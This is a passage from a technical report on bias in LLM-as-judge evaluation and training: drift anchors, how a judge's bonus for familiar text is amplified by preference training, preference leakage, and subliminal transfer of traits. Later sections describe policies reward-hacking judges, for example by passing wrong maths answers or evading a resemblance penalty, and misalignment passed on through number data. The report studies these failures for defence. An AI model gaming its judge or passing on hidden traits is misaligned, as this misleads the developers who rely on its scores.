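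The developer also needs human scores to choose the right correction. In the case where people rated both groups at 0.70, subtracting 0.06 from relatives' scores and 0.02 from the others would restore the old scale, including its favouritism of 0.03. To remove the favouritism as well, the developer would have to subtract 0.09 and 0.02. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* makes a similar distinction for exams, where measures of drift compare scores with past scores and don't directly measure accuracy. A single adjustment based on equal numbers of both kinds of anchor would subtract 0.04 from everyone and leave the favouritism at 0.07.

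A test for this difference requires more anchors than a test for general drift. In Sunkavalli's study, the standard deviation of the score change across essays was 47 to 104 points out of 1,000, or roughly 0.05 to 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale. With a standard deviation of 0.10 and 20 anchors in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.04 difference would be about −0.02 to +0.10. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, a test would need about 100 anchors in each group, or 200 in all, compared with about 50 for a general shift of 0.04.

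The number of families also matters. Suppose the unrelated anchors come from three families whose scores changed by +0.05, +0.02 and −0.01. Their average is still +0.02, but the relatives' +0.06 now looks less unusual because one unrelated family gained almost as much. More anchors from the same three families wouldn't settle whether the relatives' gain is unusual, because the uncertainty comes from differences between families.

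The two groups of anchors should also be similar in quality. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. If all the relatives' anchors had been like the strong proposals and all the others like the weak ones, the test would have shown a gain of 1.23 standard deviations for relatives even with no favouritism. Developers could match anchors by human score or compare the changes within each level of quality.

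An update may also change which models most resemble the judge. A version trained on another developer's outputs could become more like that developer's models, even though the family labels stayed the same. With an open judge, a developer could measure how much more predictable each anchor became to the new version, and check whether the anchors with the largest increases also gained the most in score. Predictability is a reasonable first measure because it accounted statistically for much of the family bias that Awuni and colleagues found.

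A developer who monitors a judge continuously could adapt Li's bets by drawing one related and one unrelated anchor each time and betting on the difference between their gaps. If the judge became equally lenient towards both groups, the average difference would not change, so the same limit on false alarms would apply to changes specific to relatives.

### When anchors fail

Developers can create false drift by choosing anchors that scored well. Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and a judge grades each one correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors each time. Of 100 answers that pass, about 80 will be good. If the same judge grades those 100 again, it will pass only about 68, although nothing has changed. A developer who picked anchors for the judge's relatives from their highest-scoring answers, but picked other models' anchors at random, could therefore miss a real increase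 in favouritism.

*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows that ordinary paired tests can find drift where there is none when testers select responses by their original scores. The paper instead takes responses that had the same original score and compares their later scores with a second set of scores from the original period. A developer could get this second set by having the old judge grade the anchors twice before retiring it, or avoid the problem by choosing anchors at random.

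Anchors also become stale. If the developer changes what counts as a good answer, a judge that correctly applies the new standard may disagree with the old human scores, so people have to score the anchors again. Anchors from old models may also be too easy. If both versions of a judge give them nearly full marks, a new bonus would barely show in the scores.

Replacing a few anchors at a time, and having the same version of the judge grade the old and new ones, links scores from one period to the next. But errors accumulate across these links. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.02, a comparison across four links has a standard error of 0.04. Comparing each version directly with human scores avoids this accumulation, as long as the human raters keep the same standard.

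Netflix uses fresh examples to keep up with changes in its catalogue. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that check Netflix's short explanations of why it recommends a film or series. During tests, people rated about 300 new explanations each week, and the system would raise an alert if a judge agreed with the majority much less than a typical human rater did. It also checked new titles separately. No alert occurred in a five-week trial, so the process for retuning a judge wasn't tested. Fresh examples can't replace fixed anchors, because a larger gap between judge and human could mean either that the judge has changed or that the new examples are harder to grade.

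Anchors can also leak into the judge's training data. A new version that has learned the human scores could reproduce them on the anchors, and the monitor would show an improvement even if the judge still overrated related models everywhere else. Zhang and Yang found that Qwen 3.6 could identify 29% of their research proposals, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. They call this their weakest finding, and identifying a proposal doesn't prove that it was in the training data, but the result shows that two versions can differ in how much of a test set they recognize. Developers should keep the human scores private and reserve some anchors that no judge has graded. If a new version matches people much better on the used anchors than on the reserved ones, the used anchors have probably leaked.

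Even good anchors may not represent a new candidate. A model from a developer not in the anchor set might write in an unfamiliar style, or its developer might have trained it on the judge's outputs. Treating the model as unrelated to the judge would then leave any extra credit in its score. Before giving such a model a final position, a leaderboard should have people grade a random sample of its answers, as for any candidate that needs its own correction, and then add some of those answers to the anchor set. Until the leaderboard has those grades, it should mark the model's position as provisional.

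## When a similar model supplies the training signal

Training on a judge's inflated scores changes what the model writes from then on, and correcting the scores later doesn't undo that. Correcting the scores can fix a leaderboard, because the models being ranked haven't changed.

### From verdicts to rewards

Developers turn a judge's verdicts into training signals in several ways. In the simplest, the model being trained (the policy) writes several answers to a prompt, the judge picks the best, and the developer trains the policy to imitate it. In preference training, the judge picks the better of two answers, and the verdict becomes a label. The developer can use many such labels to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the policy to write answers that score highly. DPO skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the labels to make the preferred answers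 more likely.

A judge's score can also serve as the reward itself. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, the model being trained writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

These methods usually compare the policy's answers with one another. If a judge added half a point to everything a related policy wrote, the policy would rank too high on a leaderboard, but its training wouldn't change, because the differences between its answers' scores would stay the same. The harm comes from extra credit that varies between answers. A Qwen judge might give more to the answers that sound most like Qwen, and training would push the policy towards that style.

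### How a 0.3-logit bonus grows

Suppose a policy writes in two equally good styles, one of which is familiar to the judge. The judge gives the familiar style a bonus of 0.3 logits, so that style wins 57% of the comparisons between the two. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the gap between two rewards into a chance of winning:

chance that A beats B = 1 / [1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B)]

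Training looks for the rewards that make the labels most probable. For a win rate of 57.4%, the best gap is ln(0.574/0.426), or 0.3. The labels don't record why an answer won, so the bonus becomes part of the reward. The developer then trains the policy to maximise this quantity:

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires reward − β × ln(new probability / old probability) to be the same for every answer, which gives:

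new probability = constant × old probability × e^(reward/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes the full proof. With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the familiar style by e³, or about 20. A policy that used this style half the time would then use it 95% of the time, and one that used it 10% of the time would rise to 69%. If the developer repeated the process starting from the trained policy, the odds would again be multiplied by about 20.

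The bonus can also make the policy worse. If the unfamiliar style is better by 0.2 logits, training with a fair judge would multiply the odds of that style by e², or about 7. With the bonus, the familiar style scores higher by 0.1 logits, so training instead multiplies the odds of the worse style by about 2.7.

The factor of 20 assumes that the quality of the answers varies in the same way within each style, that the reward model learns the bonus exactly, that the bonus stays the same as the policy changes, and that training reaches the optimum. Training that stops early will produce a smaller shift. The result is also very sensitive to β. The odds rise only 1.8-fold when β is 0.5, and 1.35-fold when β is 1, which just reproduces the judge's 57%. The shift could also be larger than predicted. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small and the policy can't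 represent the ideal distribution, training tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring outputs.

GRPO usually divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If four of eight equally good answers get a bonus of 0.3, the average bonus and the standard deviation are both 0.15, so the favoured answers get an adjusted reward of +1 and the others −1. A bonus of 0.03 would give the same result. When the answers also differ in quality, the standard deviation is larger and the bonus counts for less. A slight preference for familiar text therefore has the most influence on prompts where the policy's answers are about equally good.

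In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), training after the initial stage made models' writing more predictable but barely increased their preference, as judges, for predictable writing. This is some evidence that judges would not favour familiar text more with each generation if trained policies later became judges.

### Students of a related model

A policy can acquire a judge's style before the judge grades anything if it trains on answers from a model related to the judge. *Preference Leakage* measured how this affects evaluation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained one copy of Mistral 7B and one of Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They started from versions without chat training, because that training might already have included another model's answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the trained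 copies against each other.

The leakage score compares two judges' verdicts on the same pair of students. For each student, it takes the win rate from the related judge, subtracts the average of the two judges' win rates, and divides by that average. The score is the mean of the two students' results. If each judge gave its own student a 62% win rate and the other student 38%, each student's average would be 50% and the leakage score would be 12/50, or 24%.

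For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral and 27.9% with Qwen. For students of Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. But for students of GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7%). Like the column comparison, the score can detect only differences between judges. GPT-4o and Llama may have graded each other's students fairly, or they may have had similar preferences that cancelled out in the score.

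The researchers distinguished three ways the judge can be related to the model that wrote the training data: the two can be the same model, one can inherit from the other through training, or they can belong to the same family. The researchers tested these relationships with Mistral students and with judges related to GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relationship of the judge to the data's author | Leakage score |
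|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Author trained on the judge's answers, then answered the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Author trained on the judge's answers, then answered different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4 Turbo judging for GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The inheritance results are the most troubling for anyone relying on model names. A Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers wrote the data for another Mistral model, and nearly all of the effect remained after this extra step. The low figure for older series is harder to interpret because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are weaker judges, and noisier verdicts would also lower the score.

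The effect grew with the share of the related model's answers in the training data, and it did not vanish below any threshold. It was also larger in the smallest student models. When the researchers used the related models only to label which of two responses was better, and trained with DPO, the score fell to 5.2% on average, but it varied from 7.7% on one test to 2.7% on the other. Labels alone may therefore pass on some of a judge's preferences, though much less than its text does.

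The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students, with accuracy of 41–53% when they saw one answer and 30–52% when they compared two. Yet a small trained classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. This suggests that the judges responded to features of the writing without connecting them to a particular model. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting cut it to 9.8%.

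### When the favoured feature comes with better answers

A reward model can learn to favour a feature that the judge doesn't favour. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to respond to prompts containing the words "can you" with both good answers that mentioned "AI" and poor answers that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers for each prompt became a preference pair.

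When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. But in 41% of pairs in the preference data, only the chosen answer contained the keyword, and in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. As a result, the reward model scored answers with "AI" an average of 0.61 points higher than similar answers without it, about twice the bonus in the worked example. Training with either DPO or a reward model raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19% to nearly 100%.

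Replacing the reward model didn't necessarily help. Four outside reward models that penalized the keyword still increased its use when they selected the best of up to 16 answers, because the answers containing it were better. Even when those answers were only slightly better, selecting the best of 16 raised the keyword's frequency from 11% to 33%. The frequency didn't rise when answers with and without the keyword were about equally good.

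Hahm and colleagues built this correlation deliberately and leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. A more modest test used models without the correlation. Training them against the biased reward model raised the keyword's frequency from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B's answers, but by only four percentage points, to 15.0%, in Llama-3.2-3B's.

The experiment supports one step in the worked example, that preference training can turn an association in the labels into a much stronger tendency in the policy. It also shows why similarity bias is hard to diagnose. A policy may drift towards its judge's style because the judge favours that style, or because the policy's better answers happen to use it.

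### A supervisor with the same gaps

Similarity can also make training less useful even without favouritism. Goel and colleagues tested this in weak-to-strong generalisation, where a small model trained for a task labels examples for a larger model. They paired four supervisors of 1–3 billion parameters with three students of 7–9 billion, making 12 pairs, and trained each pair on 15 language tasks. Before training, they measured each pair's similarity with CAPA.

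Students gained more when they differed more from their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation reflected how much more accurate the supervisor was than the student. After controlling for that gap, the partial correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation in gains. Like the result on judges' scores, this correlation doesn't establish a cause.

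The supervisor never graded the student's answers, so it could not give them extra credit. But it could lack information that the student needed. Suppose a student gets 25 of 100 questions wrong and its supervisor gets 20 wrong. If all 20 of the supervisor's errors are among the student's 25, the supervisor can correct only five. If the two share only five errors, the supervisor can correct 20, but it will also give wrong labels to 15 questions that the student would have got right. The student then gains only if it learns from the correct labels without adopting too many of the wrong ones.

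The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the supervisors' 79.2%. To see where the gains came from, the researchers also trained the strong models on the true answers. On questions that these models got wrong but the supervisor got right, the student was correct 42.2% of the time, which is evidence that it had learned something new from the supervisor. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but these models got right, the student was correct 71.9% of the time, so it had often kept or recovered its own knowledge.

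Subtracting a similarity bonus can't fix this problem, because adjusting a label can't supply a fact that the supervisor doesn't know. The developer needs a supervisor with different knowledge, or some correct answers.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found that a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to them, which they call subliminal learning. They told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second copy, trained on those numbers, named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

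Harmful traits also passed from one model to the other. GPT-4.1 was trained on numbers written by a copy of itself that earlier training had made misaligned. About 10% of its answers to neutral questions were then misaligned, roughly ten times the rate for the controls. The researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the training data.

The effect appeared only when teacher and student shared a base model or had closely matched ones. The researchers also proved a result for a teacher and student that start from the same weights. If the teacher takes one small training step, and the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any data, the student won't move against the teacher's change. Usually it moves partly in the same direction. The theorem doesn't imply that the effect will be large after ordinary training.

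*Beyond Owls* (2026) extended the result to skills. A Qwen3.6 teacher had learned to count letters, and a student with the same base model learned from the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose by up to 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8%. A Nemotron student's accuracy was 9.8% before training and 9.5% after.

In all these experiments, the teacher wrote the training data. A judge contributes much less, but Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* that its choices can be enough to pass on a trait. A neutral Qwen 2.5 7B wrote number sequences, and another copy, told to love a certain animal, supplied preference labels. Training on these labels increased the student's preference for the animal, while reversing the labels reduced it. A second round sometimes strengthened the effect. However,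 the researchers chose each pair by subtracting a neutral judge's score from the biased judge's, which isolates the trait far better than ordinary grading would.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, October 2026) removed that step. Small Llama and Qwen students wrote lists of numbers or invented words and were trained with GRPO, using a single judge's score as the reward. The judge was the student's own base model with a preference for one animal. The researchers paired each run with an otherwise identical run whose judge preferred a different animal, then compared how the two students' preferences changed. They found transfer in 17 of 46 settings at a 5% false-discovery rate. In two of these settings, they also trained both students on the average of the two judges' scores. The transfer disappeared, which is strong evidence that the difference between the judges had caused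 it.

The effects were small. In the 17 settings, the relative odds of the two animals' names differed between the twins by about 2–18%, and the animals that students named rarely changed. In similar tests, judges that liked rude or harsh answers shifted some Qwen students' implied choices by up to one percentage point.

The reward in this experiment was the probability the judge assigned to the student's text, with no assessment of quality. This is an extreme form of the preference for familiar text that may underlie similarity bias. A judge that writes a critique and a grade might transmit less to the student.

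Sharing a model family with the student was not enough for a judge to transfer the trait reliably. There was no reliable transfer in any setting where the judge came from the other family, or in any of 16 tests with larger judges, some of which came from the student's own family. These judges did express the trait in their scores, but they favoured different outputs, which didn't push the student in the same direction.

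*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) disputes how general the phenomenon is. To save compute, LoRA trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its weights. In the paper's experiments with teacher-written numbers, transfer was strongest at intermediate add-on sizes and vanished when the whole model was trained. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. These results make it hard to predict whether the effect will occur in a particular training run. They don't conflict with the theorem, which concerns a single small training step.

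### Lineage records and judges from other families

Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and their training data came from. The leakage experiments indicate that records of these origins would need to include the share of training data from each model, because small shares also matter. The records would also need to go back more than one generation, because preferences persisted through an intermediate Mistral model. Nobody in these studies tested whether keeping records reduces bias. Developers can use records to identify a risky pairing but not to measure the bonus, and the records will be incomplete if a supplier doesn't disclose its sources.

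Kim and Choi propose a more direct check before training. The developer states a trait and its opposite to the judge, scores a sample of the policy's outputs under each, and calculates whether the difference would push the policy towards the trait. In 12 tests with traits such as rudeness, the check identified the three cases with no transfer and the initial direction of the other nine, though the direction later reversed in two of those nine. The developer also has to name the trait in advance and have access to the policy's weights.

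Experiments more strongly support using a judge from another family against subliminal transfer than against other problems. On tasks with clear evidence, such a judge may not remove much family bias. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents cheat on machine-learning tasks, compared Claude and GPT judges on agents from their own and other families. The estimated family effects were −0.8 and +2.5 percentage points, and neither was statistically significant.

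A different family is also little protection against answers that are convincing but wrong. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems without showing its reasoning, judge its own answers and train on the verdicts. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Unrelated judges then graded the wrong answers from before and after training:

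| Judge | Wrong answers passed before | Wrong answers passed after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three must agree | 44% | 55% |

A developer checking progress with Llama or Gemma would have seen scores rise and might have concluded that the policy had improved. Training against the strict three-judge panel didn't solve the problem either. The judges' errors were correlated, as on other panels, so the policy could find answers that all three overrated.

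The judge passed 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution. When this version of the judge supplied the reward, the share stayed at zero throughout training. The method needs questions with one checkable answer, so it wouldn't work for essays. Similarity still matters, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the policy will pass the wrong answer.

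A weaker judge unrelated to the model being trained isn't necessarily safer than a strong, related one. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports a trend within one model family for policies to exploit weaker judges faster.

### Tracking the gap and rotating judges

Zhou detected the failure by comparing the judge's pass rate with answers that neither the judge nor the training process ever saw. The gap depends on two kinds of error:

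gap = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers passed − accuracy × share of right answers failed

The judge passed 94% of answers when only 20% were right, a gap of 74 percentage points. For essays, a developer could have people grade a random sample from each version of the policy and check whether the judge's scores rise faster than theirs. Comparing the judge with an independent reference in this way is the best-tested method of noticing a problem, but it can miss some. The gap can't exceed the policy's error rate, so if the policy is right 95% of the time, the gap will be at most 5 points even if the judge passes everything. Human graders who share the judge's taste won't reveal its bias. And if the developer repeatedly picks the version with the smallest gap, the reference becomes part of the selection process and gradually stops being an independent check.

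A growing gap also doesn't show that similarity caused it, since policies can exploit judges through length or false confidence too. The developer could divide the sample by how predictable each answer is to the judge. If the gap grew by eight points among the most predictable answers and two among the rest, the judge's preference for familiar text would be a plausible cause. Comparing answers of similar quality and length would strengthen the inference.

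Rotating judges between training batches should dilute individual preferences, as a panel does. If three judges each favour a different style, the average bonus for each style falls from 0.3 to 0.1 logits. But with β at 0.1, training still multiplies the odds of a favoured style by 2.7 relative to a style that no judge favours, compared with 20 under a single judge. These studies didn't test rotation, but the failure of Zhou's three-family panel suggests rotation would do little to reduce errors the judges share.

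### Penalising the estimated bonus

The family correction used for leaderboards doesn't carry over to training, because subtracting the same amount from all of a policy's answers has no effect on what it learns. A useful penalty has to vary with how much each answer resembles the judge's writing:

corrected reward = judge's reward − estimated bonus × measured resemblance

A developer must estimate the bonus much more precisely for training than for a leaderboard, because training amplifies any error in the correction. If β is 0.1 and the true bonus is 0.3 logits, subtracting only 0.2 still multiplies the familiar style's odds by 2.7. Subtracting 0.4 would divide them by 2.7 and penalise good answers for sounding familiar. Keeping the change in odds within about 10% at this β requires an error below 0.01 logits. In the earlier two-judge example, reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take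 about 185,000 verdicts per cell. Raising β reduces the effect of any error, but it also slows real improvement.

A penalty on resemblance can also fail if it measures only part of each answer. Awuni and colleagues used only the first 400 characters of each answer to measure its predictability. If a penalty did the same, a policy could learn to open in an unfamiliar style and then return to phrasing the judge favours. It could learn this without understanding the penalty, because training reinforces whatever answers avoid it. Suppose familiar openings raise the reward by 0.2 logits and familiar closings by 0.1. A penalty that cancels the first bonus leaves the second, and training multiplies the odds of familiar closings by 2.7. The monitor would show a fall in resemblance because it measures only openings.

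Related corrections have had modest results in tests. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) retrained reward models on altered examples to reduce their preference for features such as length, structure and jargon. Average miscalibration fell by 6.9%, and the average difference in how strongly models and people favoured a feature fell by 10.6%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that length and formatting are relatively easy to detect and correct. Resemblance to a judge may be harder to correct because it may involve many small features at once.

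Hahm and colleagues tried three reward models designed to resist exploitation. With one, the keyword still spread to every answer, and the trained policy beat the original more than 90% of the time. The other two limited the keyword to 59% and 67% of answers, but their policies beat the original only 64% and 70% of the time. A policy can lose real quality along with the bias when the two occur in the same answers.

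Regularly re-estimating the bonus on the policy's newest answers could catch some evasions. In the closest test, Hahm and colleagues retrained the reward model on fresh answers after each round and then restarted training from the original policy. The keyword still took over in the early rounds. By the fifth round its growth had slowed substantially, because most of the newest answers contained it and the labels had to depend on other differences, but answer quality also improved more slowly.
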